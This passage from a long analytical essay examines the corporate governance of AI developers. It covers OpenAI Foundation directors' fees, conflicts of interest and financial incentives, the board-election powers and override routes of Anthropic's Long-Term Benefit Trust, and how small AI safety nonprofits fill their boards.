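The committee is not separate from the rest of the board either. The Foundation's directors could presumably change its members, and nine of those directors sit on the company's board. The directors must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the committee's authority, but that promise doesn't mention changes to its membership, apart from the rule about the chair. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".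 Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this shows how OpenAI's leaders see the Foundation. But Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so he may only have meant that the nonprofit does no safety research.

### Fees, shares and outside investments

Before 2024, most of OpenAI's outside directors worked without pay. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a collection of the nonprofit's tax returns, shows no pay for D'Angelo, McCauley or Toner in 2023. Exceptions included Will Hurd, who received $75,000 in 2022.

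Directors' fees are now standard. In 2024, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Taylor each received $140,000, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. Nakasone and Kolter, who joined partway through the year, received $99,030 and $53,494. The return lists about five hours of work a week, so $140,000 comes to roughly $540 an hour. Companies related to the nonprofit paid all of the fees.

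Even Kolter, whom the conditions keep off the company's board, was therefore paid from the business he oversees. A fee of $140,000 is probably trivial to someone who runs a bank but could matter more to an academic. The Foundation's other directors, most of whom sit on the company's board, also have a say in whether he stays on the Foundation's board.

The nonprofit classed eight of its nine directors in 2024 as independent, all except Altman. Directors who receive fees can still count as independent because the IRS test excludes reasonable pay for board service. The classification does not show whether directors own shares.

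Nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether a current director owns part of the company. OpenAI said in 2023 that its independent directors held no equity, but several of the present directors joined later. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Received $76,001 in Pay Last Year, Filing Shows* (2024) reported that Altman has repeatedly said he owns none, although OpenAI has discussed giving him a stake. The tax returns don't settle the matter because their pay figures exclude equity (Fortune, 2024). Christiano used to work at OpenAI, and former employees own some of the shares, but the Foundation did not say in its announcement whether he has any. If OpenAI listed on the stock market, it would have to disclose its directors' holdings, as American companies must.

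The promises to the attorneys general do not outright ban directors from holding shares. The company's board could decide that a large holding is an "interest" that compromises a director's judgement, or follow Nasdaq and decide that it isn't.

Investments in OpenAI's business partners are better documented. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman and D'Angelo own shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear energy company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Taylor's company, Sierra, is an OpenAI commercial partner. Nubank, which Vélez runs, and BNY, which Vince runs, are large enough customers to feature on OpenAI's website.

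These ties differ in strength. BNY could buy AI services from another supplier with little effect on Vince's own finances. A $20 billion contract could greatly affect Cerebras's value, so its shareholders gain when OpenAI needs more chips. D'Angelo sits on the SSC, and if the committee slowed OpenAI's development enough to reduce its demand for chips, he could lose money even if he owned no OpenAI shares.

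None of this proves that a director voted on a deal in which he had an interest. The nonprofit reported in its 2024 return that it had a written conflict-of-interest policy, enforced it and required directors to disclose their interests every year. OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details, so outsiders can't check whether D'Angelo would have to step aside from a decision that affected Cerebras.

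### When the shareholder is a charity

The Foundation itself has a very large financial stake in the company, whatever its directors own personally. It had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had $140.2 billion in company shares and rights to more shares worth $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A 1 per cent fall in the share price would cost it $1.4 billion, over 30 times the $41 million it gave away that year.

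Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, thinks the 2025 agreement protects the public better than OpenAI's earlier proposals. But because so many directors sit on both boards, she told Stokel-Walker, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* argues more bluntly that the Foundation's directors largely defer to Altman.

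In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) sees the Foundation's stake in the company as an advantage, because the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation has to spend on its mission. That spending starts with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. He also stresses that the nonprofit remains in control.

The voting model used earlier for directors' shares helps to compare these views. Suppose a director owns nothing herself and thinks a dollar of the Foundation's grants does as much good as a dollar of harm prevented. Ignoring the personal cost of dissent, she votes to delay a release if

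M > 0.26 × V

where M is the public benefit of the delay and V is the value the company loses. If the company would lose $18 billion, she supports the delay as long as it brings at least $4.7 billion of benefit. The Foundation's stake changes her vote only when the benefit is smaller than about a quarter of the company's loss, and such a delay would arguably not be worthwhile anyway. She would start to reject delays whose benefits exceeded their costs only if she valued a dollar of grants at nearly four times a dollar of prevented harm.

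On these assumptions, the stake usefully restrains zealous directors rather than corrupting them. The argument is weakest where it relies on M, which nobody can measure. A director looking forward to spending $25 billion on medical research may find it easier to believe that a model is safe. This is probably the strongest version of Aprill's worry, and training in fiduciary duties won't remove it.

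In theory, the mission-only rule keeps the Foundation's wealth out of safety decisions, because directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests and the Foundation is a stockholder. But Taylor describes the grants as part of the mission, and a director who agrees could treat a fall in the share price as a loss to the mission.

The rights to extra shares make matters worse. They take the form of a warrant, which lets the Foundation buy shares at a set price after 15 years. OpenAI says the Foundation will benefit if the share price has risen more than tenfold by then. If the set price is ten times the 2025 price, each share covered by the warrant will eventually be worth

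max(S − 10, 0)

where S is the future share price as a multiple of the 2025 price. Imagine that the company must choose between a cautious plan, which will certainly multiply the price by eight, and a reckless one, which has an even chance of multiplying it by 16 or destroying the company. An ordinary share is worth eight on average under either plan. The warrant is worth nothing under the cautious plan and three on average under the reckless one. It rewards very large gains and is indifferent to how badly things go otherwise. At the end of 2025 it made up about 16 per cent of the Foundation's wealth, so it is not a minor detail.

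The Foundation could reduce the conflict by gradually selling shares and still keep control of OpenAI, because that control rests on its Class N shares. A coalition called Eyes on OpenAI wants it to diversify, though mainly to protect the money if AI companies lose value, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Some members point to California's nonprofit health insurers, which placed their charitable wealth in separately governed foundations before becoming businesses in the 1990s. Those foundations had independent boards, but the separation also meant giving up control of the insurers.

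If the Foundation held no shares, it would resemble Anthropic's trust or the old Ben & Jerry's board, which could impose losses on investors without sharing them. Selling only part of the stake, and the warrant if its terms allow, would leave the Foundation with some financial reason to avoid such losses.

So far the Foundation has had little need for cash. It has approved $1 billion of grants in the past eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Despite its name, the Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is not subject to the rule that private foundations generally have to pay out 5 per cent of their assets a year. On $167 billion, that would be more than $8 billion.

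### Who can enforce the promises?

California's attorney general can take OpenAI to the Superior Court in San Francisco over any breach of their memorandum, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. Members of the public are not parties to it, so they probably can't enforce it themselves. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

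The Foundation could in principle sue the company's directors for neglecting the mission, since it owns far more than the 2 per cent of shares that Delaware requires for such a suit. But nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be authorising a lawsuit over their own conduct.

OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in who controls the company, a change to its mission or a reduction in the Class N rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense, but would need a court to block it. The Foundation's directors must also be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior people from the company must be available every quarter.

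It is easy to check whether Kolter sits on the company's board, but much harder to prove that nine directors thought about profit when they approved a model. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI potentially in breach of three commitments by September 2026: the mission-only rule, the independent majority and the duty to give the Foundation enough staff and resources. All three depend on disputed judgements or undisclosed facts. The company must publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, which could supply some of the missing information. California's attorney general has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, and can demand information that campaigners can't.

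### What the Musk verdict left open

Musk's lawsuit was a separate attempt to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. DW reported that he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and sought $134 billion in damages. In May 2026, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

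The ruling left Altman, Brockman and the new structure in place. Because the case was decided on timing, the ruling did not establish that OpenAI had honored its charitable purpose or that its directors were independent enough to protect that purpose. It also did not test the promises OpenAI made in October 2025. California's attorney general had agreed not to object to the restructuring on condition that the information OpenAI gave his office was accurate and omitted nothing material. He could still go to court if he found otherwise.

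## How does Anthropic's trust choose directors, and who can override it?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors but owns a single share, which carries no right to profits. Its trustees may not hold a financial stake in the company either. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns about a quarter of it.

Anthropic set up the Trust in 2023 and kept it when the company's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. By the close of the offering, investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, about $94 billion in total (Anthropic, 2026). Those shares carry no vote on the Trust's directors, but the listing gave Anthropic's seven founders and its staff new formal powers.

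### Five trustees without shares

The Trust has five seats, each with a one-year term. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and designed the Trust to insulate them from any financial interest in the company. When Anthropic announced a new trustee in January 2026, it explained that sitting trustees choose new ones after consulting the company.

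The consultation lets managers comment on the people who will choose their overseers, although the trustees make the decision. The founders had more influence at the start because they helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the whole design "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' first choices can shape all later ones because the trustees choose their successors, though by October 2026 only one of the original five trustees remained.

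That trustee is the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the newest, Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment five days before Anthropic published its prospectus. The fifth seat was empty.

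None of the four trustees became known for work on AI safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). This may matter less than it would on a company board, because trustees choose directors and do not decide whether a model is safe. But they still have to recognise which candidates can judge a safety evaluation, and that is hard to do without the same skill.

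A trustee without shares can still receive a fee, but managers could not easily use the fee to pressure trustees, because fellow trustees decide who stays.

Trustees advise Anthropic's leaders as well as choosing directors, and Anthropic expects Bernanke, one of the trustees, to contribute to its economic research. This work helps trustees learn about the company, but it may also make them less independent, because they become colleagues of people they may later have to oppose.

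### From one director to four

The Trust's power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. Under the original design, it would elect one of Anthropic's five directors at first, then two, then three. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust, explain that each step depended on time passing or on how much money Anthropic had raised. This gave early investors some years before the Trust could elect a majority of the board.

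The board later grew to seven seats, four of them filled by the Trust. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a technology executive; Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 brought the number of Trust-appointed directors to four, but Kreps resigned the next month and his seat was still vacant in October.

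The table shows the seats in October 2026, shortly before the listing. The second column comes from *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong.

| Directors | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now |
|---|---|---|
| Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacancy | The Trust | The Trust |
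| Dario Amodei (chief executive) and Daniela Amodei (president) | Holders of common shares | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investors with preferred shares | All voting shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

The listing therefore took nothing from the Trust's four seats, but it moved the investors' seat into the founders' control.

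Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" board. That word protects the Trust if the founders enlarge the board. With nine seats, for example, the Trust would be entitled to at least five. But vacancies can leave the Trust's directors without a majority of those serving. With one seat vacant, they are three out of six.

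Under the charter that loops read, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. So while the vacancy lasted, Dario Amodei and the two directors whom the Trust had not chosen could win any vote that split the board between them and the Trust's directors. If Anthropic kept that rule after the listing, the Trust's directors can lose such votes whenever one of their seats is vacant.

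### What the Class T share allows

Trustees can elect and remove Class T directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. If they think Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model, they can advise against it, and if the directors ignore that advice, the trustees can replace four of the seven.

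Anthropic must also warn the Trust before certain major steps, which according to loops include transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The warning gives trustees time to talk to their directors or replace them. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes the Trust as able to block important decisions, but on loops's reading, trustees can do so only through the directors.

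This is a slow way to stop anything, because the trustees must first learn of the problem, agree that it is serious and find directors who will act differently. Those directors do not take orders from the Trust. Like the rest of the board, they must weigh the mission against other interests, and they may in good faith reach a conclusion the trustees dislike.

The rules also leave it unclear whether a decision about a release would ever reach the directors. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, and the Trust chose both of the members serving in October 2026, Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, by contrast, expressly allows the equivalent committee to halt a release.

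### Disinterested trustees, ordinary directors

In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested". It does not describe the directors they elect that way, and a trustee with no shares can elect a director who owns some.

The size of a director's shareholding matters more than whether the director has one. Suppose a Class T director receives $300,000 of shares a year and holds $1.2 million after four years. A delay that cuts the share price by 2 per cent costs that director $24,000.

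Each founder owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At $83 a share, each stake is worth nearly $20 billion, and the same delay would cost each founder about $400 million. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holdings, but each would still personally lose $80 million.

The earlier model puts these figures on one scale. Suppose a person would give up five cents for every $1,000 of public benefit and would lose $200,000 by dissenting.

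| Person voting | Own loss from a 2% fall | Public benefit needed to vote for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Director with no shares | Nothing | More than $4 billion |
| Class T director with $1.2 million in shares | $24,000 | More than $4.5 billion |
| Founder, counting only the 20% not pledged | $80 million | More than $1.6 trillion |
| Founder, counting the whole stake | $400 million | More than $8 trillion |

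The founders presumably care more about the mission than this, since they set up the Trust and promised to give away most of their wealth. But the table shows that paying Class T directors in shares would be a minor flaw, because modest grants would hardly change their votes. The consequences of dissent would still matter much more. A large grant, or shares bought before joining the board, could influence them more.

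Anthropic has also created something like the OpenAI Foundation's indirect stake. It put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which can give money to charities or support the mission in other ways. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. If the directors decide how the fund spends, a delay that costs the company $18 billion also costs their philanthropic budget $900 million. That incentive would be much weaker than the one created by the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent, but it would affect even directors who own no shares.

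### Five kinds of share

Founders often keep control of a technology company when they sell shares to the public. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic has five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote | Yes |
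| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| T | The Trust | Class T directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

There is only one Class F share. If 10 billion Class A shares are outstanding, it carries about 10.04 billion votes, and its vote count rises to match if Anthropic issues more. The founders can therefore sell or give away nearly all their other shares and still win every general vote, including the elections for the three seats that the Trust does not fill.

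The founders decide by majority how to use the Class F share. Four founders are enough for a majority, and together they own less than 6 per cent of the company. If no majority agrees, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public decides only when the founders deadlock. For example, if 70 per cent of Class A votes support a director in a deadlock, 70 per cent of Class F votes also go to that director.

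The founders' share ends once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days, but the Trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, when the founders' share ends, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders will vote on only about a third of it each year. Such boards used to be a popular defence against hostile takeovers. At Anthropic, this structure would be a second line of defence, because a bidder who won all three other seats would still face the Trust's four directors.

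Since the listing, Class A shareholders have needed only $2 million of shares to sue over how the directors balanced profit against the mission. At the offering price, that is about 24,100 of Anthropic's roughly 17 billion shares. The plaintiff could be a pension fund that thinks the directors neglected profit or a wealthy campaigner who thinks they neglected safety. Courts would probably defer to the directors in either case.

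### An executive on the nominating committee

As a controlled company, Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's rule on independent nominating committees. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and board chair, on the nominating and governance committee.

According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies for this exemption because the Trust can elect most of the directors. The founders' 50.1 per cent applies only to the other three seats. The Trust was designed to oversee management, but its power to elect directors is also why a senior manager may help run nominations.

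This matters mainly because the committee can send some of the Trust's choices of director to a staff vote, as well as dealing with the three seats that the founders control anyway. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, which neither can do alone.

There is a reasonable case for involving employees, since they know more about the company than any trustee does and many joined because of its mission. A vote before a director takes office is also more orderly than a revolt afterwards, like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

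The problem with a staff vote is that employees have a financial interest in the share price. Class E shares have no monetary value, but their holders may also own Class A shares or expect to receive some. An employee with 20,000 Class A shares has $1.66 million at the offering price and would lose about $33,000 if a delay cut the price by 2 per cent. A staff vote gives one of the groups that *Amoral Drift* calls superstakeholders a formal role in choosing the board.

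Outside investors have no vote on the directors the Trust chooses. If they disliked one, they could complain or sell their shares.

### A nominee whom management opposes

Suppose the trustees want to fill the vacant seat with Lindqvist, a computer security researcher who has publicly called for slower model releases. The chief executive and the president think the appointment would damage the business.

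The trustees first have to agree among themselves. With four in office, they could split two to two, and the seat would stay empty even if management did nothing. Suppose instead that all four support Lindqvist.

Management's first option is to persuade the Trustees. They work with Anthropic's leaders and hear management's side of most questions, so they might settle for a less controversial candidate. Outsiders would probably never learn about it. This may well be the most common way for management to influence the Trust, and no rule about shareholding prevents it.

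If the trustees hold firm, the founders cannot vote Lindqvist down, because their 50.1 per cent does not count in the election of Class T directors. Adding seats to the board would not help them either, since the Trust must have a majority whatever the board's size. They could try to rewrite the charter, but Delaware law generally gives a class of shares a separate vote on changes that would damage its rights, and the Trust holds the only Class T share.

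The nominating committee is the more promising route. Daniela Amodei has one vote on it, so she would have to persuade other members to refer Lindqvist to the staff. If the committee does not make the referral, or has no right to in this case, the trustees use their share and Lindqvist joins the board.

If the committee does refer it and the employees approve of Lindqvist, management loses publicly and Lindqvist joins the board with more authority than before. If the employees reject Lindqvist, the trustees have to find another candidate. Management cannot fill the seat itself, because only the Trust can elect a Class T director.

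Management still benefits from an empty seat, because the Trust then has three of the six directors and the chief executive has the casting vote if the earlier rule still applies. If a rejection delays the Trust's appointment by four months, management can win a split vote during that time. The trustees' best defence is to have a second candidate ready.

Suppose that Lindqvist wins the seat and the board then votes on whether to delay a model.

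| How the Class T directors vote | How the other three vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four for the delay | Against | Delay, by 4 to 3 |
| Three for, one against | Against | Release, by 4 to 3 |
| Three for, with one seat vacant | Against | Tie, which the chief executive breaks |

Lindqvist's presence is not enough, because management needs to convince only one of the other three Class T directors, and all three may think the delay is a mistake. The trustees could replace that director, but probably not before the vote, and threatening to do so might drive away the independent-minded people they want on the board.

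### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics have argued since 2023 that the Trust might have much less power than it seems to, partly because of its amendment rules. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, but it did not publish the percentage. If the percentage was low, investors could let the trustees choose directors, then take that power away if a director's decisions cost them money.

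Anthropic justified the override by describing the Trust as an experiment. It expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but wanted a way to repair the arrangement if they refused. The majority required for an override was to rise as the Trust's power grew. This is a sensible reason for having an override, and it also addresses Jesse Fried's complaint to Fortune (2026) that the directors of Ben & Jerry's "couldn't easily be removed". However, Anthropic's explanation leaves unclear how easily investors could use the override.

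A critic obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports two routes for changing the provisions on the Trust. The first required founder approval, the votes of half of the Series A shares, which an early group of investors held, and the votes of three-quarters of the other voting preferred shares. A small number of large investors might have been enough if the founders agreed with them. The second required 85 per cent of all the voting power apart from the Trust's own, so holders of little more than 15 per cent could block a change this way.

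An older version of the charter weakened the Trust in a different way. It required certain matters, listed in an agreement that Anthropic did not publish, to be approved by either 61 per cent of the directors or the director elected by the preferred investors. Even with its full majority, the Trust would have elected only three of five directors (60 per cent) or four of seven (57 per cent), so its directors could not have approved those matters without another director's support. Anthropic had dropped the rule by September 2026.

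The version from that month was also better for the Trust in other ways. Loops found nothing in it that would let other shareholders override the trustees. They could convert the Trust's share into an ordinary one only with the consent of the Trust and of large majorities of several other classes of shareholders. Loops concluded that any power investors had to dissolve the Trust must be in the trust agreement, the private document that governs the trustees.

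Loops also pointed to a separate voting agreement, which was apparently already in force and to which the Trust seemed to be a party. It could restrict whom the trustees may elect. Neither the voting agreement nor the Trust agreement was public when loops wrote on 7 October, and the Trust's terms were still undisclosed when Bilanz published its report two weeks later. Readers can confirm from the charter that the Trust has the right to choose directors, but they would need the two agreements to learn whether the trustees promised to use that right in a particular way, or how large a majority can end the Trust.

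The voting structure in the prospectus weakens the original criticism, because it changes who could assemble a supermajority. Outside investors now have at most 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they cannot reach even a simple majority unless the founders help them or deadlock. Critics had worried particularly about Amazon and Google, but those companies' Class N shares normally have no votes. If the old 85 per cent threshold applied to the new general vote, the founders would have 50.1 per cent and need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of all Class A votes.

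The founders and staff are best placed to override the Trust, if Mowshowitz is right about their joint power. The founders run the company and have billions of dollars at stake, and the staff work for them. A Trust that they can overrule together is a good defence against impatient investors, but a weaker one against a mistake the whole company is making, such as a shared belief that it must release a model before its competitors do.

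The Trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but Anthropic has also planned for a future without it. KSL reports that the prospectus describes what would happen if Class T disappeared, or if someone who did not share the mission obtained it. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose. Anthropic's stated reason for this planning is the need to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

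The Trust has power over Anthropic's board. It has filled four of the seven seats, and neither the founders nor the public can vote its directors out. Its power will matter more once the founders' share has gone, because no other single holder will then have a comparable say in who sits on the board. Until then, how much it can do depends on whether its four trustees and the directors they have already chosen would act against the wishes of nearly everyone who works at Anthropic.

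### The trustee who took a job at Anthropic

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026. He had helped lead a California working group on policy for advanced AI models. In August he left the Trust to become an executive at Anthropic.

As a trustee, Cuéllar was supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic. An executive's salary depends on the company, and an Anthropic executive would usually expect shares as well, so he could not have held both positions at once. Resigning from the Trust solved that problem. It is harder to judge his independence before he resigned, because independence tests do not cover a job that someone only hopes to get.

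Suppose a trustee could truthfully declare no financial stake, but thinks they have a one in five chance of an executive post worth $10 million over several years, and that opposing management on an important appointment would end that chance. Opposing management would then cost the trustee $2 million on average. A Class T director with $100 million of shares would lose the same amount if their price fell by 2 per cent.

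While Cuéllar was a trustee, the Trust elected Narasimhan to the board and Bernanke became a trustee. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job at Anthropic affected either choice, or that Cuéllar was considering one at the time. Anthropic might have come to value his judgement during his time as a trustee. He might also make management more attentive to the Trust's concerns, since he knows what they are.

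But other trustees, and people who might want to become trustees, have now seen that the role can lead to an executive post. If any of them sees the Trust as a route into Anthropic, the rule against owning shares will not reveal it.

Nasdaq's three-year wait applies to executives who become independent directors, not to overseers who take a job with management, so it would not help here. The Trust could close the gap by requiring trustees to promise not to work for Anthropic for two or three years after they leave. The prospect of a job would then give trustees much less reason to please the current managers, some of whom might have left by the time the wait ended.

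Such a promise would prevent Anthropic from hiring some capable people who already understand it, and some candidates would refuse to become trustees. Losing those candidates might be useful, since the rule is meant to discourage the people most reluctant to give up a future job at the company. A weaker version would require trustees to disclose any approach about a job immediately and take no further part in choosing directors until the talks had ended. That would have allowed Cuéllar to move in August if he had stepped aside as soon as the job came up.

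## How do smaller AI nonprofits fill their boards?

A few small charities study advanced AI or test companies' models for dangerous abilities. These charities have no shares, but a director may own shares in a company whose models the charity tests, be married to one of that company's executives, or work for another organisation that relies on the same donor.

### Five small boards

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dates from 2000 and warns about AI that is smarter than people. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, does theoretical research on alignment. METR, which was a team within ARC until May 2024, tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Redwood Research works on technical safety methods, and Epoch AI tracks trends in AI.

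Most of the table comes from tax returns for 2024: MIRI's own return, ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, and Civic Intelligence and Lucidodata, two websites that republish charities' data. Epoch's entry comes from its first return, as copied by Civic Intelligence, so the board may have changed since. A dash marks details that are unclear from these records.

| Organisation | Board | Founders and paid staff on it | Rule on conflicts |
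|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 directors | 2, the chair and the president | Directors must not vote where they have a conflict |
| ARC | 3 directors at the end of the year | 1, the president | Yearly disclosure, which the board reviews |
| METR | At least 1 outside director, Adam Gleave | – | Reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest |
| Redwood Research | 4 unpaid people, listed beside paid staff | – | – |
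| Epoch AI | 4 unpaid officers | At least 2 founders | – |

The records for these smaller nonprofits show no pay for outside directors. MIRI reported that its three unpaid directors each worked about an hour a week. ARC reported a quarter of an hour a week, or 13 hours a year. OpenAI's nonprofit pays its outside directors and reported that they worked about five hours a week.

On Form 990, MIRI counted three of its five directors as independent, and ARC counted two of its three. The form has no question about whether directors own shares in AI companies, and neither charity volunteered the information. The short summary of METR's conflict policy on its website doesn't mention shares either, though METR also publishes a longer version.

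### Asking people you know

Founders usually choose the first board members. *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, describes the typical young nonprofit as having a board of two or three people whom the founder trusts a lot. Karnofsky had been a director of OpenAI, and at the time he sat on the board of Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder, and on four others. He thinks such a board is fine for a small organisation, provided the founder's trust means "you'd fire me if it were the right thing to do" and not "you've always got my back". In his experience, larger nonprofits often add famous people and big donors without choosing them very carefully.

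The people an AI safety founder trusts often run other charities in the field. Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood, was on ARC's board in 2024. Gleave, the METR director, runs FAR.AI, another safety nonprofit. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, seems to have been a director of the Center for AI Policy in 2023, although Civic Intelligence's *NATE SOARES* matches people only by name. The charities also share premises. Redwood started a research centre, Constellation, and handed it over to a separate charity, according to Civic Intelligence, and MIRI's 2024 balance sheet includes a lease on an office there.

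Smaller AI nonprofits have decent reasons to recruit board members who run similar charities. Board work is unpaid, and few people understand the research, but someone who runs another AI safety charity needs little of it explained. That person probably also shares the founder's donors and many of the founder's friends, and may want to hire from the same small group of researchers. Opposing the founder could be awkward for years afterwards, which discourages dissent even though no board member owns a stake in the organisation.

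### Karnofsky's case against nonprofit boards

Karnofsky starts from the view that, to get anything done well, one person should have the power and enough time to do it. Everyone should know that this person is responsible, and the person should face some consequence if it goes badly. A chief executive generally meets all of these conditions.

A majority of directors can dismiss the chief executive or close the organisation. But in Karnofsky's experience, directors spend a few hours a year on the job and often know almost nothing about the organisation. It is unclear which director is responsible for what, so each can wait for another to act. If directors do badly, only their fellow directors can remove them.

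Company directors are also part-time, but they know they are supposed to make the company more valuable, and shareholders can replace them. A charity's directors work from a mission statement, which they may interpret differently. Karnofsky imagines a charity whose mission is to help animals everywhere. One director might want it to help as many animals as possible by turning to farm animals, while another wants it to keep helping the animals it always has. They would disagree about whether the same chief executive was doing well. A mission of reducing risk from AI is at least as vague. *How to structure a non profit board*, a collection of advice for founders, tells them to define success as something "far more specific" than reducing existential risk from AI.

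Karnofsky's main test of a director is whether they would get the chief executive replaced when that would serve the mission, and only then. He wants directors to concentrate on judging the chief executive, protecting the board's own powers, watching for irreversible disasters such as bankruptcy, and choosing and reviewing one another. On everything else they should give advice and stay out of the way. (The guide for founders notes that other people want boards to help set the strategy as well.)

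His practical advice includes:

- few directors who are also employees, and no more than about ten seats;
- regular reviews of the chief executive, for which a director interviews the people who report to them;
- a named director for each important task, such as checking the accounts;
- one director who talks to staff in confidence;
- a closed session without staff at every meeting, so that no director has to ask for one and thereby imply that something is wrong.

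A director with confidential contacts among the staff might have helped OpenAI's board in 2023. Karnofsky also recommends that directors review one another's performance, but he has seldom seen it done and can't point to a version with a good record. He gives no real examples, so the essay is best read as the opinion of someone who has seen unusually many boards.

He does say which decisions deserve the whole board's attention, including any that would raise the chance of running out of money by ten percentage points, double or halve the staff, or move a third or more of the organisation's assets to a body the board doesn't control. ARC's directors faced a decision of that size in 2024, when ARC gave METR $4.48 million as part of the separation, equal to about 60 per cent of ARC's total assets at the start of the year. Donors had given some of the money for the evaluation team, so it was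 arguably never ARC's to keep. Cause IQ, another site that compiles charity data, lists $1.8 million from Founders Pledge for that purpose.

Kyle Scott was an officer of both organisations that year and was paid $94,127 by ARC and $141,577 by METR. He was not an ARC director, so he had no vote on the grant. Both charities reported in their returns that he was paid by both organisations.

### Can a board dismiss the founder?

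A LessWrong commenter on *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* doubted that Karnofsky's main test makes sense for small charities. Many begin as one person's mission. If the board dismisses that person, the charity will probably struggle for a while and then fail, so the directors are really choosing between supporting the founder and closing the charity. The commenter thought they should close it when its donors would want them to, but pointed out that the chief executive, not the donors, picks the directors.

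Two of the charities in the table, ARC and MIRI, have survived changes of leader. Christiano was president of ARC in 2022, and Jacob Hilton had replaced him by 2024. MIRI has had three chief executives or executive directors since 2014, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. The charities' returns don't show that the directors forced any of these people out, so these changes aren't evidence that either board would remove a leader.

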